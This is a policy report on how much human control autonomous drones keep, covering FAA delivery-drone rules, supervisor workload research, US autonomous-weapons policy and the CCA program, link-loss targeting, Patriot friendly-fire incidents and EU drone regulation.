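The FAA has also paid for research on larger numbers through ASSURE, an alliance of universities. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviews about 100 papers, mostly on groups of two to twenty vehicles, and none of the studies used real aircraft on missions like those companies plan. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* describes a planned small trial in which people would supervise deliveries on a campus. The ASSURE team dropped human trials in September 2021 to do more computer modelling, partly because no suitable systems were available.

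The models covered a supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones. Since no data existed for such numbers, the researchers had to choose how workload would grow. They reasoned that supervising is mainly a matter of scanning a screen, and that people scan larger groups more efficiently. Adams and colleagues later wrote the relationship as

*workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)*

where *n* is the number of aircraft, *a* is the workload of watching one, and *r* sets how fast workload grows. With their value of 0.5 for *r*, going from 10 aircraft to 100 raises workload by only about 53%. If every aircraft added the same amount, it would rise tenfold. The choice of curve therefore settles much of the answer in advance.

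The method did badly when the researchers checked it against the Wing simulation. The model predicted workloads of 78 with fewer aircraft and 92 with more, both well into overload, but the sensors measured about 29 in both cases. A separate ASSURE model, of drones that start controlled fires along a ridge, predicted that four aircraft would often overload the supervisor. The researchers suspected that this was too pessimistic, given their experience in the field.

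The models are more useful for comparing ways to handle an emergency. When part of the airspace had to close, grounding the affected drones lowered the supervisor's workload because fewer were left to watch. Workload also rose less if the supervisor could hand a drone in trouble to a specialist who dealt only with unusual events. People in the industry told the researchers to expect about one such event per drone per week, and said the drones would handle most of them alone. For 100 drones operating 15 hours a day, that is roughly one event an hour, which a specialist could easily handle.

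If a storm over a whole city led ten supervisors to hand over ten drones each, the specialist would have a queue of 100. ASSURE did not model the specialist's workload, several emergencies at once, or one emergency that leads to another.

### What the approved ratios count

Operators already have permission for one person to supervise far more aircraft than in most of the experiments. Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, and Zipline (2026) gave their companies' figures in slides for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports a smaller figure for Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones.

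| Operator and permission | Ratio | Source and date | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, under US air-carrier rules (Part 135) | 1:32 | Raju, May 2026 | No more than six launch sites per pilot |
| Wing, under US small-drone rules (Part 107) | 1:100 | Raju, May 2026 | No limit on launch sites |
| Zipline, regulator not named | 1:100 | Zipline, May 2026 | None given |
| Sunflower Labs, FAA waiver | 1:6 | Design Development Today, undated | Six drones in flight at once |

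These are the dates of the slides, so the companies may have received the approvals earlier. Raju also lists a 1:50 ratio for Wing in Australia, but that figure comes from the company, not the Australian regulator.

Wing's two US ratios differ by a factor of three, although a supervisor's attention does not depend on the rules that cover a flight. The ratios are therefore poor evidence of how many drones one person can handle. Each is the ratio a regulator accepted for a particular kind of operation after reviewing the aircraft, the company's procedures and the supervisor.

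Wing's limit of six launch sites per pilot tends to limit how many neighbourhoods, weather conditions and streams of crewed traffic the pilot has to follow. Six sites of the size Wing plans for Houston could hold 144 drones, but only 32 could fly at once under the same pilot. In the Oregon State simulation, pilots had up to 24 sites, four times as many as the air-carrier permission allows.

One pilot can also cover many more drones than they can supervise in flight at once, because the drones spend much of their time on the ground. Sunflower Labs says that a pilot who can supervise six simultaneous flights can serve at least 18 installed drones, because each drone flies up to eight hours a day, a third of the time. That works if somebody schedules the patrols so that more than six rarely overlap. If the 18 drones took off independently at random times, more than six would need to be in the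 air about 39% of the time. If a power cut set off alarms at every site, all 18 might need to launch together, and 12 would have to wait.

The proposed Part 108 rule would limit the size of some companies' active fleets, which is different from limiting how many aircraft each person supervises. To set a limit per person, a regulator could ask an operator to demonstrate that an ordinary supervisor, near the end of a shift and with a full load of aircraft, can handle the worst event the operator expects to affect many drones at once. A supervisor who has to reroute drones one at a time might find 32 too many, while one who can safely land them all with a single command might manage 100.

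## Which decisions military drones leave to people

One person can supervise 100 delivery drones because an ordinary delivery requires almost no human decisions. An armed drone may fly itself just as well, but somebody still has to decide whether to fire a weapon, and at what. Armed forces therefore treat flight control and weapon control separately, as the US Air Force does with its newest drones.

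### Uncrewed wingmen

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35, carrying sensors and air-to-air missiles. GeekWeek's *Potężna flota dronów dla F-35 i F-47. Ważna deklaracja USA* describes them as semi-autonomous, with limited direct control by a pilot. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October.

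Anduril said that nobody steered the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle on its first flight. The aircraft followed a mission plan, adjusted its own controls and returned to land at the push of a button, while an operator watched. General Atomics said in February 2026 that the YFQ-42A's onboard software had carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. These are high-level commands, much like those a delivery supervisor gives.

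Firing a missile requires a person's approval. On 15 July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force confirmed that only a human operator can authorise a weapon's release. Because the target was digital, the test showed that the sequence worked, but not that the operator could tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one. The Air Force's assurance also doesn't specify how much the operator must know, so someone could satisfy it by clicking "approve" on the software's suggestion without studying the sensor picture.

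The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June 2026. It awarded separate contracts for the software that runs their missions (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), so it could change how much the aircraft decide without buying new ones. In September it named the aircraft Vengeance and Fury and set a target of at least 500 by 2032, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as an increase over its recent plans.

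A fighter pilot who commands several of these aircraft will also be flying a fighter. In NASA's simulations, military drone pilots found three aircraft about the most they could comfortably manage, and they did not have to authorise weapons use. Requiring a person to decide when to release weapons could therefore limit how many armed drones that person can use at once, even if the drones fly themselves.

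### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

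This classification does not depend on who steers the aircraft. An armed drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is semi-autonomous if a person selects every target. If a pilot hand-flew the same drone but its missile selected its own target after launch, the missile would be an autonomous weapon. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones.

Under the directive, designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Weapons must pass realistic tests. A weapon that can't complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions must break it off or get more input from the operator. Three senior officials must also review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military needs, and semi-autonomous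 weapons don't need it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. The directive doesn't specify when the judgment must happen, so an operator might judge every shot, or a commander might judge once, before launch, that a weapon suits a certain area and kind of target.

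Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, favours emphasising judgment before a weapon is deployed. In War on the Rocks, he argues that "loop" language falsely implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. He also points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Some flexibility makes sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets has to act much faster than a drone watching a building. But without a definition, an outsider cannot easily establish that an operator exercised too little judgment.

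In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate the action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that phrase does not specify which decisions are critical.

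Liang reports that a Senate committee approved a draft law in June that would require supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The House committee's version was less specific. The Senate version would bring into weapons law the argument that a pilot should be able to take the controls, though manual controls would not help an operator who had lost the link to the drone.

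### The Red Cross and the United Nations

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and the scale of their use. People would also have to supervise these weapons closely enough to step in and switch them off.

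Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons define them much as the Pentagon does. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes them as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition also covers systems that have existed for decades. A treaty therefore has to specify which of these weapons to ban and which to restrict.

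UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. In November 2026, member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

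The Greek site InfoCom reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, but a vote there does not bind the countries that object.

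### When the link fails after a person has chosen

Suppose an operator watching a drone's camera feed selects a military vehicle as a target. The link then fails or an enemy jams it, and the drone completes the approach alone. The definitions depend on who selected the target, and here a person did. The dispute is over whether the software is still carrying out that selection or has begun to make its own.

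Some would say that once the operator has identified a vehicle and decided to attack it, the software only steers the drone to the target, much as an autopilot holds a position. Existing missiles such as the AIM-120 also work this way. A person authorises the launch, and the missile uses its own radar to home in towards the end of its flight. The US directive supports this view, since it classes weapons that guide themselves onto a target an operator has selected as semi-autonomous. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and a weapon that corrects its course may be less likely to hit something else.

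The other answer is that each correction depends on a new judgment about what the camera shows. To follow the vehicle, the software has to keep identifying which object in the picture the operator chose. If the vehicle disappears behind a building and a similar one comes out, following the second vehicle amounts to selecting a new target, even though the software is only meant to steer.

The risk grows quickly with time. Two seconds after going out of view, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second can be anywhere within 30 metres of its last seen position, an area of about 2,800 square metres. After a minute, the radius is 900 metres and the area is about 2.5 square kilometres, 900 times as large. Many more vehicles could be in that area, and the software would have to pick one.

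Perfect tracking would solve only part of the problem. An ambulance might stop beside the targeted vehicle, or the vehicle's crew might get out and surrender. The drone would still be approaching the vehicle the operator chose, but the operator might no longer want to attack it. The law of war requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. If the link is down, the change may not become apparent to anyone.

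The steering answer is convincing when the drone has the target in continuous view and the remaining flight is short enough for the operator to have foreseen what would be there on arrival. It is much weaker when the software has to find the target again, or when people could have entered the area since the operator last looked, so the length of the outage matters more than whether the final movement looks like steering.

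Under the 2012 directive from the U.S. Department of Defense, if an uncrewed platform lost its link, a semi-autonomous weapon on it could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could continue towards the chosen vehicle but not choose another. The 2023 text omits this rule. A weapon designed to choose a new target would now count as autonomous. Senior officials would generally have to review the design before anyone used it, but they could approve it.

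A delivery drone that loses its link carries out a predetermined safe action, such as landing. The closest equivalent for an armed drone is to break off the attack. That would protect people who had entered the area, but an enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the link. This is one reason militaries are interested in drones that can finish an attack on their own. Horowitz expects communications to be unreliable in an Indo-Pacific war.

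Reports from Ukraine suggest that some drones already operate with less human control. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their communications link, identified and attacked targets using onboard AI. The details come from a drone developer. In July, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was found to have cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could intervene, but a person may still have chosen the target before launch.

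### The Patriot's unused veto

A person may fail to stop a mistaken attack even with a working link to the weapon. The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, has modes with different levels of autonomy (Scharre, 2023, *Noteworthy*), and its operators can prevent it from firing. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery's electronic identification signal got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile. Nobody stopped the engagement, and the Patriot shot down the Hornet, killing the pilot.

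British investigators found that the first crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software, so their excessive trust in it came from Army training.

That trust was especially dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its missile alarms.

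A minute was enough time to withhold fire, but the people who fired on the Tornado lacked a reliable second source of information. Their screen showed the software's classification, and the electronic check that might have contradicted it had failed. To use their veto, they would have had to doubt the display while believing that a missile might be about to kill them.

The CCA rule has a safer default than a veto, because the drone does not fire if the operator hesitates. It might not have saved the Tornado, though, because the crew that shot it down decided to fire. An operator who authorises a shot from a YFQ-44A needs a way to check the target that does not rely on the software's label.

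Under the 2023 directive, supervised systems that defend bases against urgent attacks do not need senior review if they target equipment rather than people. Scharre counts aircraft as equipment for this purpose, although the Tornado had two people inside. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the directive's next version would prevent friendly fire against US troops and warned that weaker safeguards would make it more likely.

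## How the United States regulates who flies a drone

American civil aviation law is based on who is responsible for the flight. Over the past decade, the FAA has required that person to do less and less of the flying, through two sets of rules and a proposed third. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers small drones in general. Part 135 covers companies that carry other people's goods by air for pay. The proposed Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

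### Part 107: one pilot, one aircraft

The FAA issued Part 107 in 2016 for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for the flight and has final authority over it. That person needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires passing a knowledge test but not a flying test. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, well enough to tell which way it is heading and whether it endangers anyone. In an emergency, the pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as the emergency requires.

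In Part 107, the FAA requires the pilot in command to always have "the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the rules. If somebody without a certificate is at the controls, the pilot in command must also be able to "immediately take direct control". This second requirement is close to what supporters of manual control want, but it guards against a beginner's mistakes rather than software errors. Only the first requirement applies to a flight on autopilot, and a high-level command may satisfy it. For example, if a drone is heading for airspace where it has no permission to fly, a pilot who can order it home can direct it well enough to stay legal.

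Part 107 therefore allows a drone to fly without anyone steering it, as long as someone can redirect it. A legal glossary from the National Academies describes the command link as inherently required for safe operation, even when a flight is completely autonomous.

The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". Because the pilot can't steer the drone once control is lost, they have to meet this duty before take-off, by choosing a route away from people and checking what the drone will do if its link fails.

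Part 107 is stricter about how many drones a person may handle at once. Nobody may act as remote pilot in command or observer for more than one. The FAA can waive both this limit, as it did for Sunflower Labs' six security drones, and the line-of-sight rule. But Part 107 suits individuals better than companies. DroneLife (2025) explains that responsibility fell on the individual even when they were flying for an employer. Waivers had to be in one person's name, so a company's permission to fly could depend on a single employee.

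### A delivery pilot with four commands

Part 107 does not apply to air carriers, so most of the large delivery companies fly under Part 135, which the FAA wrote for charter and commuter airlines. Many of its requirements are designed for aircraft with a pilot on board, so drone companies need exemptions from them. Six operators had exemptions by September 2023.

The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) is the version granted that month to UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline. Until then, UPS had kept the pilots of its four-propeller Matternet M2 drones at the launch and landing sites. It now planned to move the pilots to a control room in Kentucky to oversee flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. It also wanted to use a ground radar instead of observers to watch for other aircraft. The exemption made this possible, although UPS still needed separate approval for the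 radar.

The M2 flies a programmed route that the crew cannot alter. UPS told the FAA that the pilot can override the automation with four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. If the drone's software determines that the drone can no longer fly safely, it releases a parachute without a command from the pilot.

Along with these four commands, the pilot in command has many duties. Before each flight, the pilot must check that enough trained staff are available and briefed. During the flight, the pilot must give way to all crewed aircraft and keep the drone well clear of them. If the drone flies off and might leave its permitted area, the pilot must tell air traffic control immediately. If the pilot loses contact with ground staff, the drone must stay out of their area until contact returns.

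Avoiding other aircraft is the hardest of these duties. On UPS's radar display, an aircraft is blue at first. It turns white when it heads for the zone where alerts begin, and yellow when it enters that zone but should pass at a safe distance. If the computer predicts that the aircraft will come too close, the aircraft turns red, a voice repeats "warning", and the pilot must act. UPS defined a safe distance as 250 feet (76 metres) vertically or 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally.

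Suppose a helicopter is flying towards the drone at 400 feet and 50 metres a second, and the drone is at 275 feet, about the height UPS planned. Holding position would not help, so the pilot orders the drone to land. It has to descend 125 feet (38 metres) to be 250 feet below the helicopter. At 2 metres a second that takes 19 seconds, during which the helicopter covers about 950 metres. The helicopter must still be 610 metres away when the drone reaches that height, so the pilot has to give the order while the helicopter is at least 1.56 kilometres away. Each second the pilot delays adds 50 metres to that distance.

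Manual controls would make little difference here, because a pilot flying the drone sideways at 15 metres a second would need about 40 seconds to open a gap of 610 metres. An earlier warning would help the pilot more.

A lost link is a more serious problem for this system. The radar is on the ground and the pilot makes the decision to avoid an aircraft, so a drone that loses its link also loses its protection from other traffic. It flies to the nearest safe landing zone with no way to detect a helicopter on the way. When ALPA, the airline pilots' union, raised this objection, the FAA required UPS to assess the link's coverage and reliability in every area, analyse its lost-link procedures and report each failure. The FAA also reasoned that few crewed aircraft fly below 400 feet away from airports. These measures make a collision less likely, but the drone still cannot avoid one by itself.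 Zipline's drones do not depend on the link in the same way, because they carry microphones to detect aircraft.

### Responsible for what the screen shows

ALPA also told the FAA that UPS's pilots would have "little or no operational control" of their aircraft. The FAA responded about the quality of the radio link but did not address that description. Elsewhere in the exemption, it wrote that responsibility for avoiding other aircraft "lies squarely on the PIC" (pilot in command).

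The person supervising the drone is still called a pilot but no longer does most of the work that title used to describe. Part 107 defines a control station as the equipment a pilot uses "to control the flight path". The exemption calls it a pilot interface, and its definition puts monitoring the drone before controlling it. If the radar shows a helicopter in good time, the four commands are probably enough and it is fair to hold the pilot responsible. But if the radar misses it, the pilot is responsible for avoiding a helicopter that never appeared on the screen, which is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

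UPS also carries some of the risk, because breaking any condition voids the whole exemption. The conditions require UPS to report every "intervention" within 24 hours, and also to investigate it and send the FAA a final report. Interventions include any hold or return to base that the pilot orders because something looks wrong. Every month UPS must also report how often its drones landed immediately, whether a person or the aircraft made each decision, and why.

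The public debate about whether people rescue drones largely lacks records like these. The reports go to the FAA, which could use them to count how often UPS's pilots step in and compare the pilots' decisions with the software's.

### Lower qualifications with each amendment

UPS's first drone pilots held commercial pilot certificates, which normally take about 250 hours of flying to earn. A later amendment let them hold the simpler remote pilot certificate if they completed the company's training. The 2023 version also relaxed their medical standard, requiring an examination every two years, or every five for pilots under 40, instead of every year.

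The new medical standard was more lenient about colour vision, which could matter to someone reading blue, white, yellow and red symbols on a radar display. The FAA therefore required that the display not rely on colour alone if any of the pilots has a colour-vision restriction. UPS's audible warnings would help to meet this condition. This is a sensible way to relax a standard, because the FAA identified what the old rule protected against and found another protection.

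The Transport Workers Union objected to dropping the commercial certificate requirement before the FAA had written an equivalent for drones. The FAA replied that it had overseen UPS's training for more than two years and that, in the data it collected, people with remote pilot certificates and extra training performed comparably to those with commercial certificates.

That comparison is the best evidence the FAA has offered that conventional flying experience adds little to a supervisor's work. But it applies to a job with four commands and a fixed route. Nobody was steering an aircraft, so a pilot's feel for one could hardly have affected the results. The FAA can use the comparison to judge whom a company like UPS can safely employ, but not whether a police force following a suspect could manage with staff who have the same qualifications. UPS itself planned to retain some conventional experience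 by requiring the person supervising the pilots to hold a commercial certificate.

The FAA also noted that human observers get tired and distracted, and that radar avoids both problems. But it would not let UPS replace the observers with radar until the company had shown test results and the FAA had evaluated the system.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA described exemptions like this one as "steps toward rulemaking", and on 7 August 2025 it published the proposed rule they led to (FAA, 2025, 90 Fed. Reg. 38212). The rule would replace most one-off exemptions for BVLOS flights with two standard kinds of approval.

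A permit would cover lower-risk flights and limit drone weight and fleet size. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones. To exceed the limits, it would need a certificate, which would involve a longer review, closer oversight, a formal training programme and a safety management system for finding and reducing risks. Wing's plan for Houston allows up to 24 drones at each of 75 sites, or 1,800 in total, so a company that size would need a certificate.

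The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at a certified operator. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including everyone else's training. Flight coordinators would "directly oversee aircraft operations" and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. Neither would need any FAA pilot certificate, but both might have to pass a government security check that includes fingerprints.

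The title "operations supervisor" is slightly confusing, because the coordinator is the one who supervises the flights. Pilot Institute says the coordinator has "tactical oversight" and functions very much like a traditional pilot in command. The main differences are that the coordinator has no certificate and only limited controls.

| | Part 107 | UPS's exemption under Part 135 | Proposed Part 108 |
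|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching the flight | Remote pilot in command | Pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
| FAA certificate | Remote pilot certificate | Remote pilot certificate, plus approved company training | None |
| What the person must be able to do | Direct the drone so that it obeys the rules | Keep it clear of other aircraft and order it to land | Intervene to keep the flight safe |
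| Aircraft at one time | One, without a waiver | As many as the FAA authorises for that pilot | Decided case by case |
| Main responsibility for safety | The pilot | The pilot in flight, under conditions that bind the company | The company |

The FAA proposed requiring five hours of experience for Part 108 staff. That is far less than the 250 hours needed for a commercial certificate, but stricter than Part 107, which sets no minimum flying time for a remote pilot certificate. Pilot Institute criticised the proposal's 14-hour duty days, but UPS's exemption already allows them, with a limit of 50 hours a week, ten hours' rest before each shift and one day off a week.

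The manufacturer would state how many drones one coordinator can oversee, and the FAA would assess each company's proposal to fly several at once. The manufacturer is well placed to know how often its drones need human help and whether one command can land them all, but it knows much less about the storms, helicopters and staff at a particular site. Its figure is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as proof that a given control room can handle that many drones, so the FAA's review would have to cover local conditions.

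Responsibility would move from the person to the organisation, which Commercial UAV News calls a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability. This would end the awkward arrangement in which a company's waiver belonged to one employee. It would also remove a person with legal authority to make the final decision. The fact sheet gives neither the supervisor nor the coordinator the "final authority" that a pilot has under Part 107, although a summary may leave out such a detail. A coordinator who wants to cancel a profitable flight in bad weather would need that authority, or something like it, in writing.

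The proposal would require operators to report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication, so they would have to report a delivery drone that broke up in an empty field. This would improve the public record if the FAA published the reports.

### Does the proposal ban manual control?

Under a requirement called simplified user interaction, the drone's automation has to handle the flying so that the coordinator in charge can rely on a few high-level commands. Pilot Institute explains that this limits the coordinator's access to the aircraft and reduces the need for a human pilot to stay involved in the flying.

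Critics call the rule a ban on manual control. DLA Piper (2025) summarises their comments under the heading "Prohibition on manual pilot control", but the complaint it reports is that the emphasis on automation and simplified interfaces "effectively precludes" a pilot in the loop. In both accounts, the obstacle is the kind of drone the rule would allow, and neither cites a clause that forbids manual flying. The FAA's fact sheet does not mention manual control.

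Under the proposed Part 108, a company could fly drones without manual controls or anyone trained to use them. In practice, the proposal would exclude most hand-flying, since a coordinator cannot steer a drone whose interface offers only "hold", "return" and "land". It is less clear whether a manufacturer could add a control stick as a backup and still have the drone accepted. That question is narrower than the dispute suggests, but it matters to an inspection company whose drones fly themselves for most of a job and need a pilot for the last few metres.

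If the final rule leaves this open, the technical standards that manufacturers would have to meet may settle it. The FAA plans to accept drones under standards agreed by industry rather than issue traditional airworthiness certificates. A standard could, for example, require the stick to be disabled except in an emergency, or require software to check every stick command before the drone moves, as in the system designed by Nelson and colleagues.

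### The FAA's reasons

DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasons for shrinking the pilot's role. According to the FAA, that role has decreased as drones have become more autonomous, and it will keep decreasing. The agency said the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight", partly because a drone has nobody on board who could take control.

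Most of that passage describes what companies already do. It shows that a rule requiring hand-flying would be out of date for Wing or Zipline, but an industry's reliance on a technology is not evidence that it is safe. The point that nobody is on board is stronger, but like the lost-link argument, it is a reason to require good automation, not to rule out manual controls as well. UPS's training data support the FAA's reasoning better than this passage does, at least for delivery flights.

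Flying without a pilot or observer watching the sky also affects other aircraft. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft, and the pilot or an observer watches for them. UPS's pilots have the same duty and use a radar to help them detect other aircraft. Under Part 108, drones would have to give way to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that did not broadcast would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. In those circumstances, a balloonist or crop-sprayer would have to avoid a small drone that is hard to see from the air.

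This proposal attracted more opposition than the loss of the control stick. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, more than half of the first-round comments were about right of way. The FAA took the unusual step of inviting more comments until 11 February 2026, but only on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

The FAA did not include manual control among the topics it reopened. Operators, emergency services and others had objected to losing it. A coalition that included AOPA asked the FAA to keep some form of certification for key staff. The FAA does not appear to have answered any of them publicly, but it may do so in the introduction to the final rule, where agencies normally respond to comments.

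### Waiting for the final rule

Part 108 is not yet law, although some trade websites describe it as final. In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and then 16 months to issue the final rule. The FAA published the proposal almost a year late, so the final rule is due by 7 December 2026. As that deadline approached, AVweb (2026) reported that the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Missing the deadline would not cancel the proposal.

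The reviewers may have changed the text since the public last saw it, so the final rule could treat manual control differently. For example, the FAA could define simplified user interaction to allow a backup control stick, or it could create a separate approval for BVLOS flights with a certificated pilot.

Paul Rossi, safety director of the drone operator Causey Aviation Unmanned, said many companies with short-range BVLOS waivers did not know whether they could keep flying under Part 107 or would have to move to Part 108, according to AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety*. For a company that hand-flies inspections under such a waiver, this could matter more than the wording about interfaces. If the waiver remains valid, its pilots can keep flying by hand whatever Part 108 requires.

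In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use Section 927 of the 2024 law, which lets it waive any of its regulations for a drone operation. Applicants must meet the same safety standard as for an exemption like the one UPS holds, but they do not have to show that the flights would benefit the public, according to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026).

The FAA listed four considerations that could make an operation eligible, and any one of them may be enough. One is that the flights are infrequent and valuable to society, as in disaster relief or search and rescue. A mountain-rescue team that wants to hand-fly a drone behind a ridge a few times a year fits that description well. A police department that sends a drone to emergency calls every day flies too often to fit it, and would have to qualify on other grounds, such as using a new technology.

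## How other aviation authorities treat automated and autonomous flight

Aviation authorities outside the United States tend to ask whether a person can intervene in a drone's flight, but are less clear about what that person must be able to do. Suppose a five-kilogram delivery drone flies beyond visual line of sight, 60 metres above a suburb, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. Its supervisor can order it to land at any moment, but cannot steer it, hold it in place or send it home. The European Union, Britain, Australia and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, all have rules or policies relevant to such a drone, but none has stated outright whether being able to order a landing is enough.

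### What counts as autonomous in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The definition does not depend on how capable the software is. A drone that follows a fixed route with no radio on board is therefore autonomous, but one that plans its own way around a storm is not if the remote pilot can intervene.

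The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains "autonomous" differently to the public. According to its web page *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, an autonomous drone uses AI to cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set beforehand, and its pilot has to "take control" in situations it wasn't programmed for. By that account, the drone that avoids the storm could be autonomous, but the one without a radio is not. The page only explains the regulation, which is the law, but an operator could reasonably conclude from the page that a pilot needs more than a "land" button.

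The regulation sorts flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground and drop nothing, and the pilot must normally keep it in sight. The pilot must also "have the ability to maintain control" of the drone unless the link fails. EASA does not allow autonomous drones in this category. They can fly in the "specific" category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and in the "certified" category, which covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers.

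A BVLOS delivery normally belongs in the specific category, where the pilot's general duties no longer include maintaining control. The pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and end the flight if continuing might endanger people or property. For an autonomous flight, the operator doesn't have to name a pilot but must still allocate the pilot's tasks.

Some operators in the specific category don't need the authorisation if they declare that they will follow a standard scenario. In the scenario for flights within sight over closed-off ground in populated areas, the European Commission limits each pilot to one drone at a time and again requires the pilot to be able to maintain control of it. The Commission therefore requires this ability mainly for operations that no authority has examined in advance, while other safeguards can take the pilot's place in operations that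 an authority does examine.

### How the risk assessment credits people and machines

Most operators in the specific category use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by an international group of regulators. EASA adopted the current version, 2.5, in September 2025 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA is meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours.

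An operator first scores the ground risk, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the air risk, based on how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. The two scores together determine a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, and a higher SAIL requires stronger evidence of safety. A ground score of 3 would put the delivery drone at SAIL II where crewed aircraft are rare and at SAIL IV in moderately busy airspace. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the drone's design.

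The table gives the strength of evidence required for four safeguards that concern human error.

| Safeguard | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained crew | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Automatic protection against commands that exceed the drone's limits | Not required | Low | Medium |
| Systems that detect or correct other human errors | Not required | Low | Medium |
| Displays and controls that suit the people using them | Low | Low | Medium |

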